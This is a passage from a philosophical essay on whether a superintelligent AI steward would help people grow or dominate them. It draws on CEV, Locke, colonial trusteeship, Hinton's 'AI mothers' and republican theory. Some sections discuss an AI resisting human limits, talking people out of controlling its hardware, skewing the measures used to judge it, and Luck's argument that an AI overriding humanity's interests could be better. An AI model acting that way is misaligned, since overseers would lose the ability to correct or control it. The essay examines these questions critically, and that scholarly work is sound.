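Philosophers were arguing about idealized selves before anyone proposed building one into an AI. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2012 essay, traces the idea back to the nineteenth century and explains why it fails to ask only what a person would want if she were better informed. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no such wish. Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids this problem by making the idealized self an adviser. What is good for a person is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. An enhanced Ruth's love of difficult mathematics would therefore not be enough to make it good for the Ruth who drove buses, because the enhanced Ruth would have to want it for her.

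Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this kind of approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies four of his objections to CEV:

- A person's idealized selves at different times may give conflicting advice.
- Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one may spoil a person's judgement of the next. An adviser could live each in turn with amnesia in between, but when all the memories came back it might be unable to weigh them fairly.
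- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- After such a superior existence, the adviser might think its original would be better off dead, much as people might regard their own lives after severe brain damage.

The essay suggests simulating many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade like a parliament. This deals with the conflicting advice and removes the need for amnesia, but the last objection remains. The essay also defends CEV more generally by arguing that it only has to estimate a person's good well enough to be useful, while Railton was trying to say what that good is.

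One reader thought the last objection was easy to answer, because the superior self would recommend raising the ordinary person to its own level, not killing her. Idealized advisers would then naturally support growth. But if their superiority distorts their view of whether her life is worth living, it could also distort their view of how badly she needs to change. Another reader worried that each member of the parliament might argue for whatever life would make the person most like that member.

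Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that the AI should correct the distortion. People feel losses more sharply than gains of the same size, so the AI should construct a volition that compares outcomes directly, with knowledge of how the actual person would experience them. That volition would count an improvement in her life as a joyful gain without counting her present state as a terrible loss. He added that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but that this was no reason to give him any. By the same reasoning, an enhanced Ruth's delight would not by itself show that the AI should enhance her. The AI would have to consider how she would judge that delight by her present values.

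The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a person must care what such an adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this affects them, but if she has none, she may not care what it wants. Rosati also argues that an adviser able to appreciate very different lives from the inside would be too changeable to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks she shows that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He suggests defining full information as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. For Ruth, that would keep her adviser recognizable, though what she is capable of knowing would change if she took the treatment.

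David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize people's desires at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes Enoch's analogy with a watch. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right. Likewise, if people's desires make things good for them, it is hard to see why improved desires should have more authority than their actual ones. If improved desires are only better at detecting what is good, then something other than those desires makes it good.

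Sobel defends idealizing despite his earlier criticisms. He compares it to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleanses her palate between flavours so that she knows what each one is really like, and information about a possible life similarly helps a person know what that life would really be like. Enoch disagreed in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

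Sobel's reason supports some of Yudkowsky's clauses better than others. "Knew more" helps a person judge by the tastes she already has, but "had grown up farther together" may change those tastes, and it would take a further argument to show that what she would then like is what she really wanted. Yudkowsky argues that people wish to be better than they are, so they already aspire to change in that direction. This works for Fred, who wants to stop hating, but less well for Ruth, who may have no wish to become cleverer. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2004 that CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no duty to agree with it. So even on his view, a person who disagrees with her extrapolated self is not necessarily mistaken.

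### Whether extrapolated wishes would agree

CEV works only if people's wishes converge on at least some things. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than there is now, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or impulses people would disown. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI should shut down safely rather than force an answer.

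A coherent extrapolated volition could be worse than an incoherent one. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish at heart and vote to exclude the other 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. Arbital suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result, but not to edit it.

Some recent work rejects the hope of convergence. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that wars, trade disputes and competition for resources show that humanity has no coherent objective. This evidence is about people as they are, so it can't refute the claim that people who knew far more would agree, but no one has observed such agreement either. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to support many actors with different goals, and does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

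In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of humanity's extrapolated volition and hold other avenues open. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. Similarly, people might agree that a safe enhancement should be available but disagree about who should take it and how fast. An AI acting on CEV would then offer growth and let each person decide whether to accept it. If people turned out not to want the offer, a benevolent AI might never make it.

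### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that actual people do the reflecting. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill describes the long reflection as a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. He now treats it as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia", a state from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future. He compares humanity to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground.

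*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025) lists the long reflection and CEV as candidates for the same task, but they have very different implications for human growth. An AI could in principle finish an extrapolation while people slept, whereas a long reflection takes place in human minds and institutions, and people keep what they learn from it.

Growth in wisdom might not stay with any particular person for long. Robin Hanson's critique, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, quotes proposed lengths for the reflection from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, which is 40,000 generations at 25 years each. Unless people lived far longer than they do now, civilization might grow wiser while each person started from the beginning and died at about the usual age.

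Critics also doubt that people could run such a period well. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* looks for ways the plan could go wrong in practice, including ways its proposers never intended. *For A Deep Reflection* defends the idea, saying Ord did not mean it as an exact proposal and arguing that careful planning is worth a great deal when the decision may affect a sextillion star systems.

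A more awkward problem is the order of events. The reflection is supposed to begin once humanity is safe and before it does anything irreversible. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that becoming safe would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and cognitive enhancement, which are the things people were going to reflect on. If a steward enhanced people first, it would have chosen what sort of minds did the reflecting. If it forbade enhancement until they had finished, their minds might not be good enough to settle the question. It could perhaps avoid both problems by offering small, reversible changes, though someone who had come to understand more might not want to go back.

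## Care that aims at independence

A steward that followed extrapolated volition would help people grow only if a wiser humanity would want it to. Another argument for growth is that a loving parent works towards the child's independence, so an AI that loved people would presumably do the same for them. This argument generalizes from parents to all carers, including those whose dependants are adults.

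### When parental power ends

John Locke gave the classic account of why parents' power over their children must end. Some people derived the absolute power of kings from the power of fathers. Locke replied in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that fathers have no such power. He held that children are not born equal to their parents but grow into equality, and he compared parents' rule to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. In his view, parents have this power only because they have a duty to feed and educate the child, so a father who stops caring for his son loses it, and a foster-father who takes over the care acquires it.

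In Locke's account, a son does not have to match his father's abilities to be free. Locke accepts that talent and virtue raise some people above others, but he denies that this gives them any right to rule. The son is free once he has enough reason to understand the law he lives under, because that was what made his father free. English law presumed that he had it at twenty-one. This threshold competence falls well short of capability parity. The son may remain less able than his father all his life and may still need his father's money, but his father can no longer command him.

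Locke's account is hard to use in defense of a superintelligence that rules adults, since adults have already passed his test. Defenders of such an AI might answer that the test has become harder, because adults are as unready to decide what to do with a galaxy as a six-year-old is to sign a mortgage. But Locke gives guardians authority only to carry out their duty to teach, so an AI could not appeal to him unless it taught people how to make such decisions.

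Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) describes parents' duty to hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can use them. A toddler has no use for the freedom to choose a career, but her upbringing can destroy that freedom before she is old enough to want it. One of Feinberg's examples is Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. No upbringing can keep every option open, since time at the piano leaves less for the gym, but some close off far more than others. A superintelligence could violate a right of this kind by taking nearly all the galaxies within reach, even if nobody alive could have used one.

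A parent can sincerely aim at a child's independence and still have too much power over the child in the meantime. *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (Gheaus, 2020) treats power as dominating when it fails to track the interests of the people under it. By that standard, ordinary parenting dominates children, because parents have so much power and society requires so little of them to gain or keep it. Gheaus thinks eliminating this domination would sacrifice too much of what is valuable in raising children, so the aim should be to minimize it. In a discussion under *Having slaves and raising children*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, Gheaus agreed with a reader that compulsory public education and teaching children to be autonomous could help. Another post on the blog, *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, argues that every child should have close, lasting relationships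 with several adults, since children don't choose their parents and have little chance of leaving them. People under a single superintelligence would have no comparable alternative to turn to.

### What studies of parenting show

Many studies have examined whether children do better when parents support their autonomy. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) pooled 238 of them, with more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. Autonomy-supportive parents consider the child's point of view, give reasons for rules and involve the child in decisions suited to her age. Psychologically controlling parents rely on guilt, threats and the withdrawal of love.

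Autonomy support had a correlation of 0.30 with children's well-being and statistically accounted for about 9% of the variation in it. The correlation fell only to 0.26 when the researchers held psychological control constant, so supportive parenting is more than the absence of manipulation. Psychological control had a correlation of 0.26 with ill-being, such as anxiety and depression. This correlation fell to 0.20 when the researchers held autonomy support constant. The main results were similar across the regions with enough studies to compare, but Africa, South America and Oceania each had too few. About three-quarters of the studies were cross-sectional, so they cannot show whether supportive parenting makes children happier or happier children are easier to support.

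In these studies, "autonomy" means acting willingly, so a daughter who gladly relies on her parents' advice counts as autonomous. According to the theory behind the research, firm limits are also acceptable if they are fair. The results give a steward reason to listen to people and explain itself, but it could do both forever without handing over any power.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, with humans in the place of a child who never grows up. He proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton expects any smart AI that acts on its own to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doesn't think people will be able to dominate it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more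 intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

He explained the idea more fully in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution made mothers highly responsive to their babies. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. Technology executives imagine themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant, but Hinton thinks people should accept that they are the babies and build an AI that cares more about them than about itself. It could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because the baby would suffer. If one AI mother turned on people, the others might be able to restrain her, which is the closest his proposal comes to providing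 the additional adults that a child needs.

Hinton repeated the proposal several times in 2026, though he may have become less sure that an AI's concern for people would last. In October he told an audience in Tenerife that developers should build in a lasting concern for people, but questioned whether it could survive in systems able to change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026, based on a report by the news agency EFE).

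Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied a small version of this problem with the AI as the child. A "mother" network trains a second network to judge which actions would harm simulated people, and then leaves. The second network can earn rewards from its own task, but sometimes a simulated person needs water before a deadline. A veto blocks any action the network has learned to judge unacceptable, whatever the reward, as long as an acceptable action is available. Networks with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the design shields the veto from the network's own rewards, and Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep it, which Hinton's hope depends on.

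Even if the care lasts, a baby has very limited control over its mother. It can get milk and a clean nappy by crying, but it has no influence on where the family lives or whom she votes for. People with this much control over an AI could make it attend to their distress, but they would not be steering civilization.

A good mother also raises a child who stops needing her. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a LessWrong post whose author describes it as "riffing", draws a different conclusion from Hinton's comparison. It argues that a superintelligence should give people more agency as civilization matures, just as a parent lets children make small mistakes where nothing terrible can happen and gradually removes support as they become more competent. Hinton's appeal to evolution also weakens his own conclusion, because natural selection would not have favoured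 mothers who kept their babies helpless, since babies who never grow up have no children. Developers who copied maternal care from nature would presumably also copy the way mothers gradually withdraw it.

Hinton does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest he has come is telling Zhao that a mother with a disabled child who will never be as clever as she is still wants the child to do the best it can. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he showed a slide at a Toronto conference saying that AI mothers should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". So his AI would want people to grow, but only up to a limit. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think technology could raise that limit. If they are right, people's full potential is much less limited than Hinton suggests, and an AI mother of the kind he describes would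 have reason to offer people enhancement.

Other critics reject the comparison with mothers altogether. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's point that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton has said that an assistant is someone you can fire, but "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as a recommendation, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hopes to share control, because children can eventually leave home and humans might not be able to leave an AI's care.

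### Guardians of whole peoples

Governments have claimed guardianship over adults before, often describing them as children. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he compared such rule to leading-strings, the straps once used to hold up toddlers, and allowed them only to teach a people to walk alone. Mill thus used the idea that care aims at independence to justify empire. He wanted the despotism to end when people were ready, but he proposed no independent judge of when that was.

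After the First World War, Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of more advanced nations because their inhabitants were supposedly not yet able to stand by themselves. It called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation". Some Ottoman territories were to receive advice until they could stand alone, but the article let South Africa govern South West Africa as part of its own territory, without mentioning independence. Article 76 of the United Nations Charter (1945) went further by making progress towards self-government or independence an aim for every territory in the new trusteeship system.

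In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared in Resolution 1514 that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The resolution passed by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

Guardians who judged when their wards were ready for independence had a poor record. South Africa extended apartheid to South West Africa and stayed after the UN ended its mandate in 1966. The territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990. In 1955 the Belgian academic Jef van Bilsen suggested freeing the Belgian Congo over thirty years, which many Belgians thought recklessly fast. The Congo became independent five years later with fewer than thirty university graduates. It was certainly unprepared, but Belgium had run its schools, and a guardian that neglects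 a ward's education can use the resulting ignorance as a reason to keep control.

A guardian may also give up control too early for its own convenience. Britain assured the League that Iraq was ready, and Iraq became independent in 1932 under a treaty that let Britain keep its air bases. The next year Iraqi troops massacred members of the Assyrian minority, whose safety had worried the League's commission. In Somaliland, by contrast, the General Assembly gave Italy ten years from 1950 to prepare the territory for independence, which came slightly ahead of schedule. Fixing a date in advance takes the decision about when to leave away from the guardian, but it doesn't ensure that the people will be ready.

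These guardians wanted land, minerals and military bases, so their record may be weak evidence about an AI that wanted only people's good, and better evidence about keepers who call themselves stewards. A superintelligence could judge people's readiness far better than a colonial office could. But people living under it would have to take its judgement on trust, much as the colonies did, and they might have no General Assembly to appeal to. Resolution 1514 avoids this problem by giving people authority before anyone has certified their competence, which means accepting that they will sometimes govern badly.

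### Dependants who will never be independent

Some good care does not aim at independence. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay writes about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, does not speak and will need help with everyday tasks all her life. Her parents clearly care for her, though she will never be independent. Locke leaves people who never attain enough reason to be free under their parents' government for life, and he treats them as exceptions to the ordinary course of nature. Kittay objects to theories of justice that treat dependence as an exception, since everyone is dependent in infancy and most people are again in illness or old age. Sesha's carers still help her to develop. The title of one chapter, "Not My Way, Sesha, Your Way, Slowly", comes from something her long-time carer learned from working with her.

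Domestic animals are a harder case, because humans bred them to be dependent. Some animal rights advocates, notably Gary Francione, would look after the existing animals but stop breeding more, so the dependence would end when the last of them died. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject that conclusion in *Zoopolis* (2011). They do not think dependence is undignified in itself, and they propose treating domestic animals as fellow citizens, with people who know them well interpreting what they want. As in Francione's proposal, a superintelligence could end human dependence by letting humanity die out in comfort. The original claim is therefore incomplete, because care cannot simply mean ending dependence by any means.

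Humans can also decide whether to make other animals cleverer, and hardly anyone thinks a dog's owner has let it down by not trying. But George Dvorsky argues in *All Together Now* (2008) that once the technology exists, people will have an obligation to enhance animals' minds and bring them into society. He adapts John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of society without knowing what position they will have in it, so that they don't know their species either. Sarah Chan concludes in *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009) that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals.

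Anyone who thinks a superintelligence must enhance people, but that people need not enhance chimpanzees, has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. The most plausible difference is that people can understand an offer of enhancement and ask for it or turn it down, while chimpanzees cannot. In that case the superintelligence's obligation comes from what people want for themselves, and a large gap in ability is not enough to create it. This would also explain why the superintelligence need not press enhancement on Mr Bloggs, who has understood the offer and prefers to stay as he is.

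Real care therefore does not always work to end dependence, but a narrower claim is true. Someone who cares for a dependant will not, without good reason, keep her less capable than she could be and wants to be, and will give up authority over each part of her life once she can manage it, even if she is not yet an equal. A superintelligence that met this standard might look after some people forever, but it would have to offer growth to those who wanted it and could safely have it. It would also have to leave adults in charge of everything they can already manage, which is most of their own lives. If it told them they were not ready for the rest, they would have good reason to want a second opinion, given the history of trusteeship.

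## Whether a kind superior is still a master

A superintelligence that left adults in charge of their own lives, and helped everyone who wanted to grow, would be a better guardian than any colonial power. But republican political theorists, who take their name from the Roman republic and not from any modern party, would still consider it a master because it could stop doing these things whenever it liked.

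### Doors and doorkeepers

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done the most to revive the republican idea of freedom, compares it with two rivals in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). Thomas Hobbes thought a person was unfree only if something stopped him from doing what he wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin thought a free person must have every door open, even those he doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If someone else can shut any door at will, the person gets through only with the doorkeeper's permission.

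In *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, Mantzavinos (2021) imagines Pettit explaining this to a student using the example of Nora from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and denies her almost nothing except macarons, which she can hide in her skirts. Yet nineteenth-century law gives him enormous power over what she may do, so her liberty lasts only as long as his goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American colonists similarly complained that although they might owe London only a penny in tax, a government that could take that penny could also take their last one.

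In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit sets three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

- It is able to interfere with the other, whether or not it ever does.
- It can interfere arbitrarily, which means that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as she herself sees them.
- The interference would affect choices that she is otherwise in a position to make.

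The second condition makes some interference compatible with freedom. A tax inspector interferes with citizens but does not dominate them if they control the law he enforces. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican liberty to AI, likewise describes this kind of freedom as both more and less than an absence of interference.

Power is not arbitrary when the people under it can contest it effectively. Pettit thinks that in a state this requires courts, independent media, protest and elections, through which citizens share control of the laws equally. Those who dislike a law could then put it down to bad luck without having to suspect a hostile will behind it.

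Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" for relations between citizens. They are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that comes from unequal power. A timid person with nothing to fear therefore passes the test, while a slave fails it even if he is defiant. The test does not require equal wealth or influence. A republican could therefore accept an AI that was much cleverer than people, provided its cleverness gave it no uncontrolled power over them.

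### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that a superintelligence would inevitably have a master's power over humans. Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets, and objects that people who need luck to survive are already unfree. Most researchers who fear superintelligence try to ensure that it will be friendly, which Sparrow calls the problem of making sure that AI does not eat us. Even if they succeeded and the AI did not want to eat us, it would still be able to.

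Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be their master, just as a dictator who does this is still a dictator. Such interference is compatible with people's freedom only if they could resist it.

Sparrow sees some merit in the idea that the AI could ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service under a parliament, but he thinks that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept and lose power if it fails to convince them. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so it would consult people only because it chose to.

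A superintelligence's builders might try to give it a permanent desire to serve humanity. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He thinks an AI that merely never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with hardwired desires would really be an agent. Fixed desires would also make permanent any mistake the builders had made about people's interests.

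The AI would fail the eyeball test too. Sparrow expects people to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will react. Both seem less likely if the AI is reliably kind. Nora would have little reason to flatter a husband who could never turn against her, though she would still need his permission.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should recognize that prospect as a threat.

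### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* by putting God in the AI's place. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us. God could interfere in our choices, and we would have no control over that interference. So we should want God not to exist. Luck thinks this conclusion may surprise people who favour Pettit's account of freedom.

Luck borrows a more philosophical conception of God from Richard Swinburne, to avoid the God of the Old Testament, who played a part in the death of Job's children. Swinburne's God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and Swinburne argues that he must therefore be perfectly good. Everything Sparrow says about the AI seems to apply to this God as well. Nobody could look him in the eye as an equal, and his goodness does not give people control over him. He might consult them before sending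 a flood, but they could not remove him if they disagreed.

The comparison also weakens Sparrow's point about hardwired desires. A perfectly good God cannot want to do anything immoral, but believers usually still consider him an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. These examples don't show that engineers could build such an incapacity into a machine.

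Someone who still wants God to exist has to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first, that we should want to be free. He describes two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that transform people and make them decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests when it is right to do so, and it stops the attack.

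The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free, not maximally free. An AI that optimized our freedom would give us as much as possible while keeping the power to interfere for the right reasons. It would not use that power to prevent every wrong. It should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly. Luck finds some support in Gheaus's view that parents must keep some dominating power to care for their children well.

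He argues only that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent to hold this power, our loss of freedom would not make building it bad. He is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent, and he does not claim that building it would be good.

### Where each argument holds

Luck does not deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, so Sparrow's main claim still holds for anyone who accepts Pettit's definition of freedom. But Sparrow does not show that the loss of freedom would outweigh everything such an AI could give people. He says only that the benefits would have to be spectacular, and supporters of the technology think they would be.

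But Luck's two futures do not show that republicans are wrong to want freedom from domination. Humanity ends up dominating everyone else in the first, so a republican could prefer the second because it contains less domination. The story supports a power to stop people from attacking others, which is much narrower than a power over whether Ruth, the retired bus driver, accepts a treatment for her memory. The power also does not have to be beyond everyone's control. If the alien civilizations had a share in directing the AI, its intervention would be more like the arrest of a burglar under a law that protects everybody. Luck could reply that corrupted humans would disable any check they controlled. That is a good reason not to give humans sole control of the check, but the aliens could still have some control over it.

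The comparison with God has a further weakness, because nobody decides whether God exists. People can accept a power that already exists and still refuse to create one. Pettit thinks a state does not dominate people merely by existing, since the worldwide system of states arose from many uncoordinated actions. That reasoning would not apply to a superintelligence that a company set out to build.

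Luck also quotes a 1997 passage in which Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes, and suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore conflict with Sparrow's. The passage reads more naturally as a worry about human failings. A republic of incorruptible members would be very different from a human population with one incorruptible ruler.

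### What enhancement would change

An AI that enhances people still dominates them if it can take the enhancement away. Suppose a man accepts an implant that greatly improves his reasoning, and the AI maintains it. He can now follow arguments that he couldn't follow before, but the AI could switch the implant off after a quarrel, so he may depend on its goodwill more than he used to.

Making a human as intelligent as the AI would not free him either. Nora could be cleverer than Torvald, and the law would still put her in his power. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, the student mentions Epictetus, an enslaved Stoic philosopher who sought freedom by mastering his desires. Epictetus's wisdom did not reduce his master's rights over him, and Pettit and the student agree that such inner freedom is no guide to designing political institutions.

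Growth would still help people contest what the AI did. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theorists of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. People who cannot tell when a decision is arbitrary cannot make much use of a right to challenge it. Growth could also make interference harder. For Pettit, domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the stronger party to interfere. If enhanced people could detect and obstruct the AI's abuses, it would dominate them less, even if they remained far less intelligent.

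Removing domination altogether would take a change in power that the AI could not easily reverse. Nora needs property of her own, a right to divorce and a court that will enforce both against Torvald, because his promise to behave would not free her. Legislators can take away Torvald's power because it comes from the law, but a superintelligence's power would come largely from its own ability. Rost points out that republicans usually deal with domination by reforming institutions, which cannot remove domination that comes from a gap in ability. He thinks the problem calls for new theory.

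Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different objectives could check one another. People would then have somewhere to appeal, as Nora would with a court. But if the AIs reached an agreement, people would have several masters. Humans might instead keep control of what an AI would need to coerce them, such as power stations, weapons and the computers it runs on. But a much cleverer AI might talk them into giving these up. People who had grown enough to resist its persuasion would be safer, which is perhaps the best republican argument for growth.

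If people grew until they held power comparable to the AI's, the AI could no longer dominate them at will. But Mr Bloggs, who refused enhancement for his wife's sake, would then have to worry about powerful neighbours as well as the AI. He would need the same legal protection against them that Nora needs against Torvald.

### The case for accepting a superior

Pettit regards freedom as one good among others. In Mantzavinos's dialogue he calls it a "gateway good", because a society that secures it will have to secure other goods too, such as medical care and access to justice. A steward would provide many of these anyway, so people living under one would have less need of freedom as a way to get them. Someone who values freedom mainly for what it brings could reasonably decide that an excellent life under a kind superior was worth more than freedom.

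A good life does not seem to require being the best at anything. Almost everyone is worse than somebody else at whatever they do, and people still play chess although computers have long beaten the world champions. *Varieties of doom*, however, argues that if a machine painted, composed and governed better than anyone, people would be left "wallowing in our own inferiority", even if it were benevolent and generous. They might also be lonely, since their friends would rather spend time with the machine. The loneliness seems the greater danger, because a mediocre pianist can be happy if her family likes to hear her play, but perhaps not if they would all rather listen to the machine.

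Defenders of permanent inequality can also point out that people already live under institutions whose work they could not do. Few voters could set interest rates, but as Rost explains, legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its officials with help from economists, and replace its leaders. These checks are partly independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee. Central banks therefore show that people can live well with experts whom they can still assess. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's work.

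People may be able to judge an authority without understanding its reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions, so they might need to know only its record. Rost doubts that this would work for a superintelligence, which could change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also influence the measures people used to judge it. Some results are hard to fake, however. Parents would probably notice if their children were ill, but their children's good health would not show whether the superintelligence was a steward or a keeper.

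Some people would choose to be looked after. Luck quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet" and have others take care of us all the time. On Pettit's account, Wozniak would lose freedom even if he welcomed the arrangement, though he might think the loss worthwhile. But an AI with power over everyone would also rule people who hadn't volunteered. Wozniak could change his mind, and his grandchildren would never have made the choice. Permanent inequality is easiest to defend for people who can leave it, but for them it wouldn't have to be permanent.

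### Humans who serve ants

All these defences assume that a kind superior could do people good. Conitzer uses seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants to show how a large gap in understanding could prevent this. The humans try to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on contentedly with their tasks. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants would be better off without such helpers, but they could not understand what an anteater farm was even if someone tried to explain it.

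Restrictions that prevent this kind of disaster also prevent the humans from helping. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection. If they may only act in ways the ants would recognize, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug. Giving the ants a veto would not help much, since they could not tell the drug from a poison.

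The last two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In one, they may do anything except alter the anthill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, but never ask whether the ants, who do not know what a planet is, might have liked to live on one. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. This is close to extrapolated volition, and Conitzer is not sure the Council's question has a meaningful answer, because ants that could consider it would have to be different from what they are.

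The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since people can ask questions and learn from the answers. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He sees little reason to be confident of this, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

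He also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, so his pessimism applies to people who have not grown. Whether they would need to grow depends on why they could not follow the AI. Rost distinguishes between reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that no human mind could follow even if all of it were visible. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the first problem for people as they are now. The second would remain unless people's minds changed or the AI made only decisions that people could judge by their results.

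## Sharing in decisions without equal intelligence

Even if no human could follow an AI's reasoning, people might keep a say in what it did by choosing its aims, judging its results or refusing to let it act. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said they wanted people to stay in charge, but explained little about how that would work.

### The dispute of November 2026

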